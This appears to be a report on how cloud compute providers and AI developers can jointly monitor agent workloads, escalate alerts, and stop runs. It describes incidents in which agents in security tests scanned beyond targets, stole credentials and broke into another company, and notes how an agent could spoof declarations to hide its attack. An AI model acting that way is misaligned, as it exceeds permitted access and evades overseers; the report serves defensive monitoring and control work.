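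The earlier design by Huang and colleagues lets software inside a virtual machine send information to the provider and receive notices from it. This would have to change for safety monitoring, because an agent that had taken over the machine could use the channel to read an alert about itself or to declare its own attack a permitted test. The developer should instead send declarations and receive alerts through a separate account that its agents cannot reach.

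Huang and colleagues' system also ignores information from a tenant when it conflicts with earlier behaviour. This is sensible when a mistake would only waste computing power. But in safety monitoring, the conflict may be the first sign of a false declaration, so someone should investigate it.

### How much two alerts can show together

Suppose a developer completes a million agent runs, of which 100 go out of bounds and 999,900 are harmless. The provider's firewall raises an alert in 80% of the out-of-bounds runs and 1% of the harmless ones. The developer's transcript monitor flags 70% and 2%, respectively. These numbers are invented, but they show why matching alerts to transcripts helps.

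The firewall would flag 80 real cases and 9,999 harmless runs, so only about 0.8% of its alerts would be right. The transcript monitor would do worse, with 70 real cases among 20,068 flags, or about 0.35%. As with the detector for training runs, even a low error rate produces many false alarms for each real one when real cases are rare.

If the two systems make mistakes independently, both will flag 56 of the real cases (100 × 0.8 × 0.7) and about 200 of the harmless runs (999,900 × 0.01 × 0.02). A run that both flag therefore has a 22% chance of being a real case.

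The same result follows from multiplying odds. A firewall alert is 80 times as common in a real case as in a harmless run, and a transcript flag is 35 times as common:

odds after both alerts = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 80 × 35 ≈ 0.28

Odds of 0.28 to 1 are a probability of about 22%. An investigator who looked only at these runs would find a real case in about one of every five, compared with about one in 126 for the firewall alone.

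But requiring both alerts would miss 44 of the 100 real cases. At least one of the two systems would flag 94 of them, along with almost 30,000 harmless runs. A developer can give its staff the runs that both systems flag first and let software look up the other company's records for the rest. That search may turn up evidence too weak to trigger an alert by itself.

#### When security tests trigger both alerts

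The calculation changes if harmless runs tend to trigger both systems for the same reason. For example, a security test can trigger both because the agent scans machines over the network and discusses attacks in its reasoning.

Suppose such tests make up 0.5% of the harmless runs and always trigger both systems, while the overall false positive rates stay at 1% and 2%. The tests add about 5,000 double alerts. Other harmless runs trigger both systems by chance about 75 times, since the tests now account for part of each system's false alarms. With the 56 real cases, that makes 5,131 double alerts, and the probability that any one of them is real falls to about 1%.

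| Runs selected for review | Real cases | Harmless runs | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall alert | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Transcript flag | 70 | 19,998 | 0.35% |
| Both, with independent errors | 56 | 200 | 22% |
| Both, with undeclared security tests | 56 | 5,075 | 1% |
| Both, after checking against declared tests | 56 | 175 | 24% |

The last row assumes that the developer declares each test and its targets in advance, and that the companies set aside an alert only if the traffic went to one of those targets. It also assumes that 2% of the tests still cause a false alarm, for instance because someone forgot to list an address, and that every real case involves an undeclared destination. Under these assumptions, the declarations remove about 4,900 harmless runs from the review.

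As with layered safeguards, testing each detector on its own would not reveal how often harmless work triggers both. The two companies need to measure this before relying on double alerts.

#### Evidence from real agent sessions

Legitimate work does cause most false alarms in at least one company's data. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes a test of a system that searches agent transcripts for dangerous activity, mainly cyber misuse by the company's own users. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions:

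| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needed more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Many of the harmless sessions involved defensive security reviews, permission checks or repairs to a computing environment. To recognise them, reviewers had to compare what the user requested, what the agent did and what someone had authorised. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence in its finding was a good substitute for this context.

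The data come from one company, and the results do not show how many dangerous sessions the system missed. The test also did not add network alerts. Still, 561 of 610 sessions were authorised, which suggests that a list of permitted work could save reviewers a great deal of time.

#### What a declaration should contain

A security test's declaration should name the targets, the start and end times, the machines involved and the person responsible. Responders need more than the label "security test" to recognise traffic that goes beyond the assigned target, as the port sweep before the Hugging Face break-in did.

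An agent that leaves its permitted targets during a declared test should still trigger an alert, because the intrusions at Irregular and Hugging Face all began in security tests. Ignoring every alert from a declared test would be simpler. In the example, it would leave the 56 real cases among only 131 double alerts, provided that no real case happened during a test. If half of them did, the companies would throw away 28 of the 56.

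The provider should record when each declaration arrived. Otherwise, a developer could receive an embarrassing alert and then claim that it had planned the activity. If a test needs urgent changes, the developer can add a new entry without altering the old one.

### What the companies can keep private

Most of the matching does not require anyone outside the developer to read a prompt. It also works on confidential virtual machines, because the provider supplies network records and the developer looks up the transcript.

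| Sender | What it can send | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Alert number, time, machine, destination, bytes and type of alert | Other customers' names and traffic, and details of its network |
| Developer | Random run number, declaration number and a short answer | Prompts, reasoning, outputs, weights and model names |

Anthropic has built a similar separation into Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for searching records that its customers store themselves. The public beta opened on 23 November 2026. When the system detects possible misuse across several requests, it creates a "Safety Case" with the category of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, as Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team opens the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives the monitoring data but cannot read the prompts or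 responses.

A compute provider and a developer could exchange the same kind of record. The service shows that software can direct an investigator to the right transcript without sending the text to another company. It does not show that the two companies would agree to the exchange, since the service's customers accept monitoring in return for access to Anthropic's models.

One company's detector can also use safety signals from another's. Snowflake's system can take in signals from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, according to *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*. In its own tests, Snowflake replaced identities with aliases before a model read the session, and kept event numbers so authorised reviewers could find the original evidence.

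#### Information that leaks without any content

A run ID can reveal a secret if it contains the name of an unreleased model or a client. Random IDs avoid this, as long as only the developer keeps the list that links them to models and clients. A competitor may still be able to infer when a developer is preparing a release from the timing and number of runs, although the provider already knows much of this from billing and power records.

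Frequent queries could also reveal more than any single answer. A provider that asked about every machine once a minute could reconstruct much of the developer's schedule. Huang and colleagues limit how often each workload can send information, mainly to stop any workload from overwhelming the system. A similar limit on queries would protect privacy, especially if each query had to refer to an actual alert.

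The provider also has to protect its other customers. If an agent contacts another tenant's machine, the provider can give the developer the machine's address, which already appears in the developer's own traffic, but withhold the tenant's name. Huang and colleagues similarly notify only the virtual machine affected by a decision and give no reasons, because an explanation might reveal how the provider places its customers' work.

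#### Comparing secrets without sending them

Sometimes two companies need to know whether they have found the same stolen credential, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. They can check by comparing hashes. If the credential is long and random, someone who receives its hash cannot realistically work out the original.

Hashing does not hide a network address in the same way. IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the recipient could hash them all and look for a match. A company that asks about a hashed address should assume the other side will learn the address.

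When a run ends, the developer could also send the provider a hash of the transcript. If the two later disagreed about an incident, an auditor could hash the developer's copy and compare the result with the provider's hash to check that nobody had changed the transcript since. A matching hash would not prove that the transcript was accurate to begin with, so the auditor would also need to compare its tool calls with the provider's network records.

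## Who tells whom, how fast, and who may stop the workload

Matching an alert to a transcript achieves little unless someone who can stop the run learns the result in time. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for dealing with dangerous models already in use, recommended that developers, regulators and compute providers write a shared playbook. For each kind of incident, it would list each party's information, tools and responsibilities, when they must inform each other and how they make decisions. A playbook for a developer that rents its training machines could work as follows.

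### Severity levels

O'Brien and colleagues suggest grading alerts from "gentle" to "code red". Weak evidence would be enough for a mild response, while a shutdown would need much more. The table applies this idea to alerts from a compute provider. The times are suggestions based on how fast the incidents of 2026 unfolded.

| Level | Example alert | Time to explain it | If there is no explanation |
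|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | A training machine sends a few megabytes to an unlisted address | Next working day | The provider raises the alert to level 2 |
| 2. Warning | A machine keeps trying to reach the internet from an environment the developer declared offline | 2 hours | The provider blocks that machine's outside traffic |
| 3. Urgent | Several machines scan systems outside a declared test | 30 minutes | The provider blocks outside traffic from the whole job |
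| 4. Critical | A machine breaks into another company, or a very large unlisted transfer leaves the weight storage | 30 minutes, with the connection already blocked | The provider suspends the machines involved |

At level 4, the provider acts before asking the developer, because a thief with a fast connection could copy a two-terabyte model in 27 minutes. Either company may raise an alert's level, but both must agree to lower it.

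### The contacts on each side

The developer should name an on-call security officer with authority to stop any run, and a researcher who knows what the run is for. The provider should name an on-call engineer who can block traffic and suspend machines. If the provider named an account manager instead, finding that engineer on a Sunday would take most of the 30 minutes.

Both companies should list contacts by role, with a rota of staff covering each role, because individual employees leave. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* show how slow recovery can be when nobody answers. Google waits at least three business days, or 72 hours, for a reply to each attempt to reach a project's owners, up to a week in total, before it declares the project ownerless.

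The contacts also need a phone number or another channel outside the systems under attack. By the evening of 11 July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had a working token for the company's internal messaging platform, according to OpenAI. Responders who discussed their plans there might have revealed them to the agents.

### The first message and the answer

The provider's first message should give the details the developer needs to find the right transcript, the severity level, the deadline, what the provider has already blocked and what it will do next. AWS includes the relevant logs and the complaint from whoever reported the activity in its abuse notices.

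The message should describe what the provider observed without assigning a cause. The team that trained ROME at first mistook its firewall alerts for an ordinary security fault, and a message headed "misconfigured firewall" would have reinforced that mistake.

The developer's reply could answer the questions Google Cloud asks customers who appeal against a suspension: what caused the problem, what they have done about it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had compromised the project. The reply should also explain why the task needed the connection. OpenAI's staff let the run of 27 June continue after finding that it was a hacking test, but that would not count as an explanation unless the test's declared targets included the machines scanned.

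### Evidence and restarts

Each company preserves its own records as soon as an alert reaches level 3. The provider copies the flow records and control plane logs to storage that the tenant cannot alter. The developer does the same with transcripts, proxy logs and the list of credentials each run held.

Evidence has to be preserved early because it can disappear during the attack. On 19 July, the containers and disk volumes that agents had created in OpenAI's systems were gone by 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. Repairs destroy evidence too, so someone should copy a compromised server's disk before rebuilding it. When OpenAI took its Artifactory service offline on 5 July, it kept the storage.

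A suspension must not lock the developer out of its own logs. Tanveer116004 (2026), a Google Cloud customer, complained on Google's forum that after Google suspended their company's project, they could not read its logs or replace its keys. Nobody has verified the complaint, but a contract can easily prevent such a lockout by guaranteeing read-only access during a suspension.

The team whose run was stopped should not approve its own restart, because it has the most to gain from restarting quickly. At levels 3 and 4, the developer's head of security could approve the restart after checking that someone has found the cause and closed the route. The provider would then lift its block. If the developer and provider disagree, an outside reviewer named in the contract could decide. O'Brien and colleagues similarly list a ban on redeploying a withdrawn model until it passes an independent review.

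OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why restarting a workload needs its own rule. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. After the later break-in, the company reviewed workloads one at a time and did not automatically clear its lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI set itself deadlines of this kind in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

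Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop the run.

The rule still depends on people following it. OpenAI describes the first 30 minutes as a goal and the pause as something it expects of staff. It is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to a page. The 30 minutes also start only when the monitoring flags the activity, so if the monitor misses an attack for a day, the rule doesn't apply during that day.

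The events of 19 July show how much the deadlines could matter. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03. If staff had taken the full hour and then paused the tests, the agents would have stopped at 13:03, before they read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and took control of the underlying server at 15:59. The alert came from a tool that watches identity requests, not from the monitor that reads reasoning, but OpenAI plans to base its new escalation triggers on security signals as well as model behaviour.

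### Deadlines in providers' abuse procedures

Compute providers' published deadlines are much longer. AWS warns that it may block resources or suspend the account if a customer does not answer an abuse notice within 24 hours. A notice can set its own deadline, and customers can ask for more time under AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*. Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, also asks for a response within 24 hours in its *Abuse report obligations*, and it recommends a contact address that reaches several people. Google Cloud tells customers to fix violations "promptly" but gives no number of hours.

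The agents at Hugging Face spread from one server to several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran their first command at 16:07 on 11 July, and by around midnight they could view one whole cluster as administrators.

If a compute provider had noticed that first command and sent the customer a notice with a 24-hour deadline, the agents would have had their wider access for about 11 hours by the time the deadline passed. A one-hour deadline would have expired at 17:07, before the agents confirmed control of several more servers at 17:58. Even then, Hugging Face would have had to replace the credentials stolen by a different method that morning.

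The comparison is a little unfair to the providers. They wrote these procedures mainly for problems such as spam, phishing and hijacked accounts, and the deadlines limit how long the customer may take, not how fast the provider may act. Under its customer agreement, AWS may suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use threatens a third party. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers from using its services to violate the security of any network, which would cover an agent that breaks out of a test. But a developer can't tell when a provider will use its right to act immediately, so a frontier developer should negotiate its own deadlines instead of relying on the standard procedure.

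### Ways to stop a model

A developer can stop part of what a model does, while a provider mostly has to stop whole machines or accounts. O'Brien and colleagues list the developer's options, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. They note that only the developer can restrict particular features, but that a provider may also be able to remove the model from use. The table adds cloud companies' network and account controls, and orders the options roughly by how much harmless work each destroys.

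| Action | Who can take it | Harmless work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block one request or tool call | Developer | Part of one task |
| Block a user | Developer | That user's other work |
| Turn off a tool, such as web browsing | Developer | Every task that needs the tool |
| Limit how many requests the model accepts | Developer | Some work from every user |
| Cut selected machines off from the internet | Either | Jobs that need outside data or serve outside users |
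| Save a checkpoint and pause the run | Developer | The time the machines stand idle |
| Suspend the machines without warning | Provider | Idle time, plus all work since the last checkpoint |
| Withdraw the model | Developer; provider if it can tell which machines run it | All work that depends on the model |
| Suspend the developer's account | Provider | Everything the developer runs there |
| Delete the model | Developer; provider if it controls the storage | The model itself, and evidence about it |

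The order can change with the workload. Cutting off internet access may not disrupt a self-contained training run at all, but it effectively shuts down a service that answers users.

OpenAI sells a version of the mildest option. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can block a customer's request and return an error. The customer's software should then stop acting in that conversation, not retry automatically, and keep the tool calls and request numbers. Customers can also have alerts sent to their own software, but setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping.

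Some failures happen too fast for anyone to choose from a list. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million to a software fault in under an hour in 2012. They favour automatic triggers when a failure is fast and manual ones when the decision needs care. In the procedure above, the provider's block at level 4 would be automatic, and a person would decide whether to suspend the machines.

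A company may also have to stop a model more than once. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and blocked ExploitGym. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the responsible family of research models were shut down. OpenAI then found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. A developer that keeps a current list of where each version is running could find and stop them all much faster. The provider can't make that list because it usually can't tell which model a machine is running.

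Stopping the model does not remove the tools it left on the victim's systems. One agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. The victim therefore needs a warning even after the attack stops, and whichever company identifies the victim first should send it.

### What a false stop costs

If a provider wrongly stops a job on 10,000 GPUs for an hour, at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the idle time costs:

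10,000 × 1 × $3 = $30,000

The job also loses its work since the last checkpoint. If it saves one every hour, a stop at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or $15,000. If restarting takes another half hour, that adds $15,000, for a total of $60,000. Saving a checkpoint just before the stop would avoid the lost work, which is a reason to let the developer stop the job when there is time.

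Renting the 10,000 GPUs for 30 days costs $21.6 million. If the developer is willing to lose 1% of that, or $216,000, to false stops, it can tolerate three a month. This limit doesn't depend on the rent, because 1% of a 720-hour month is 7.2 hours and each false stop takes two hours.

The budget covers many more false stops if the provider can stop the suspicious run without stopping the other GPUs. If that run uses only 500 of the GPUs, each false stop costs $3,000, and the same budget covers 72 of them.

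These limits determine how reliably the responders must clear false alarms. Suppose they receive 100 of the most serious alerts a month, and 90 are false. Under a rule like OpenAI's, they must pause the run whenever they cannot rule out a real attack within 30 minutes. To stop the whole cluster by mistake no more than three times a month, they would have to clear at least 87 of the 90 false alarms in time, or about 97%.

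The developer can also work out when a stop is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm a stop would prevent and C the cost of a false stop. Stopping is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the earlier example, where a firewall and a transcript monitor both flagged a run, the alert had a 22% chance of being real. At that probability, a $60,000 stop pays off if it would prevent more than about $213,000 of harm. At 1%, the harm would have to exceed about $5.9 million. The harm from a break-in at another company could plausibly exceed $213,000, and the harm from the theft of a frontier model would far exceed both figures.

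Monitoring costs more than an occasional false stop. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. If the 10,000 GPUs ran only monitored inference, monitoring would cost about $4.3 million a month, or 20 times the budget for false stops. A developer that already spends this much on detection gains little by hesitating to act on what it detects.

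The length of the stop matters most. ErikaB (2026), a Google community manager, writes in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* that appeals sometimes take up to three weeks. A three-week suspension of 10,000 GPUs would cost about $15.1 million, or 70% of a month's rent. Google's official guidance was two business days, but Khaled_m (2025) described waiting more than eight days for an answer in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*. Large developers would presumably get faster attention, but they should have the time limit in writing.

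### Whether a provider should act without consent

The first argument for letting a provider stop a workload on its own is that the workload can harm people outside the contract. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to wait while OpenAI investigated. Stolen data and weights cannot be recovered, unlike the rent on GPUs left idle by a stoppage. Without this power, a provider would also have to let an attack continue whenever the developer was slow, mistaken or dishonest.

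The developer's consent may also be worthless during an attack. On 19 July, agents held credentials for OpenAI's identity and access service and for its monitoring tool's sensors. A provider that accepted a message from the customer's account as proof that nothing was wrong might have been trusting the attacker. A phone call to a named person would reduce this risk but add a few minutes.

The provider knows too little to judge many alerts. Declared hacking tests resemble attacks, so even a careful provider will stop some of them by mistake. The provider's tools are also imprecise. Suspending an account might take down the developer's public service and the monitoring needed to investigate. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in industries that depend on a model.

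A provider that competes with its tenant could also abuse the power to stop a workload. An outsider could exploit that power too, for example by sending false complaints to try to trigger an alert and disrupt a training run. A developer that fears sudden suspensions may move to a provider that monitors less or promises never to intervene.

These objections mostly concern long or sweeping stops and are much weaker against a short block on outside traffic from a few named machines. Such a block is reversible, destroys little training work and prevents further attacks from those machines on outside companies. A reasonable contract would let the provider impose one for two hours without the developer's consent, and extend it only if the developer failed to explain the traffic.

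A network block would not have been enough on 19 July, because the agents were doing damage inside OpenAI's own cloud environment. In such a case the developer is the main victim and has a strong reason to stop the attack itself. The provider should still be able to suspend the machines if nobody at the developer responds, but it should preserve their disks and leave the rest of the account running. It should never delete a model without a court order or the developer's consent.

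The contract should also say who pays if the provider stops a workload by mistake. If the provider bears the whole cost, it will hesitate in a real emergency, but if the developer does, the provider has little reason to be careful. The contract could make the provider liable only when it acted outside the agreed alert criteria.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The law sets its own deadlines, but they are for informing governments and are far too long to help contain an attack.

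In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice for these models adds numbers for the companies that have signed it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have their own limits:

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
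|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
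| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

None of these deadlines starts running when a compute provider notices a problem. A provider could watch a tenant's machine attack another company for a week without breaching any of them, although other laws or its contract might require it to act. But the provider's warning could start the developer's deadline running, because a developer that has received a detailed alert can't easily claim that it didn't know. The provider should therefore record when it sent each message and who acknowledged it.

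New York's wording lets a developer keep investigating for some time before it determines that an incident has occurred. The two companies could limit this delay by contract, for instance by agreeing that any level 4 alert the developer cannot explain within 24 hours counts as an incident for reporting purposes.

Some serious events may also fall outside the laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU duties apply once a model is on the market, and the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach was internal. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, except during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

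OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles such reports. Staff sort and investigate a possible incident, then check whether any law requires them to report it. The document commits OpenAI to meeting required deadlines but doesn't add its own limits in hours or days. A developer could easily miss a 24-hour deadline if its lawyers first hear of an incident after engineers finish investigating, so the on-call list should include someone who knows the reporting rules.

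### Testing the procedure

An escalation procedure that has never been used may fail for simple reasons, such as an outdated phone number or an engineer who lacks permission to block a machine. The simulated attacks that OpenAI plans to run with its own models can show whether a barrier holds, but testing the procedure also has to involve the people who answer the alerts.

The two companies can plant harmless events and time the response to each:

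- **A fake credential.** Someone uses a planted password. The developer's security team should receive an alert within minutes.
- **A dummy model.** A two-terabyte file of random numbers leaves the weight storage for an unlisted address that the companies control. The provider should block the transfer before it finishes.
- **A test that strays.** A program in a declared hacking test scans a machine outside its targets. The developer's staff should notice the difference and not simply reply that a test is under way.
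- **A silent contact.** The developer's on-call officer deliberately ignores a level 3 alert. The provider should block the job's outside traffic after 30 minutes.

Only a few people at each company should know about a drill in advance, and some drills should take place at night or on a weekend, since much of the attack on Hugging Face happened over a weekend. The organisers should record separate times for the event, the alert, the first call, the explanation and the block, so that they can tell whether a delay came from a slow detector or an unanswered phone.

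Drills may lead staff to dismiss a real attack as another exercise. The organisers can prevent this by giving both companies a sealed description of each drill beforehand. Responders treat every alert as real until an organiser confirms by phone that it is a drill, and they do not accept confirmation by email.

A few successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the companies plant 20 test events and handle all of them correctly, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 14%. They would need 59 successes in a row to lower that limit to below 5%. The result applies only to events like the ones they planted, so they should add a new kind of test event after each real incident.

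At least once a year, the companies should carry out a full stop and restart on a small cluster. They would learn how much work a stop destroys, how long the restart takes and whether they can reach the person who has to approve it.
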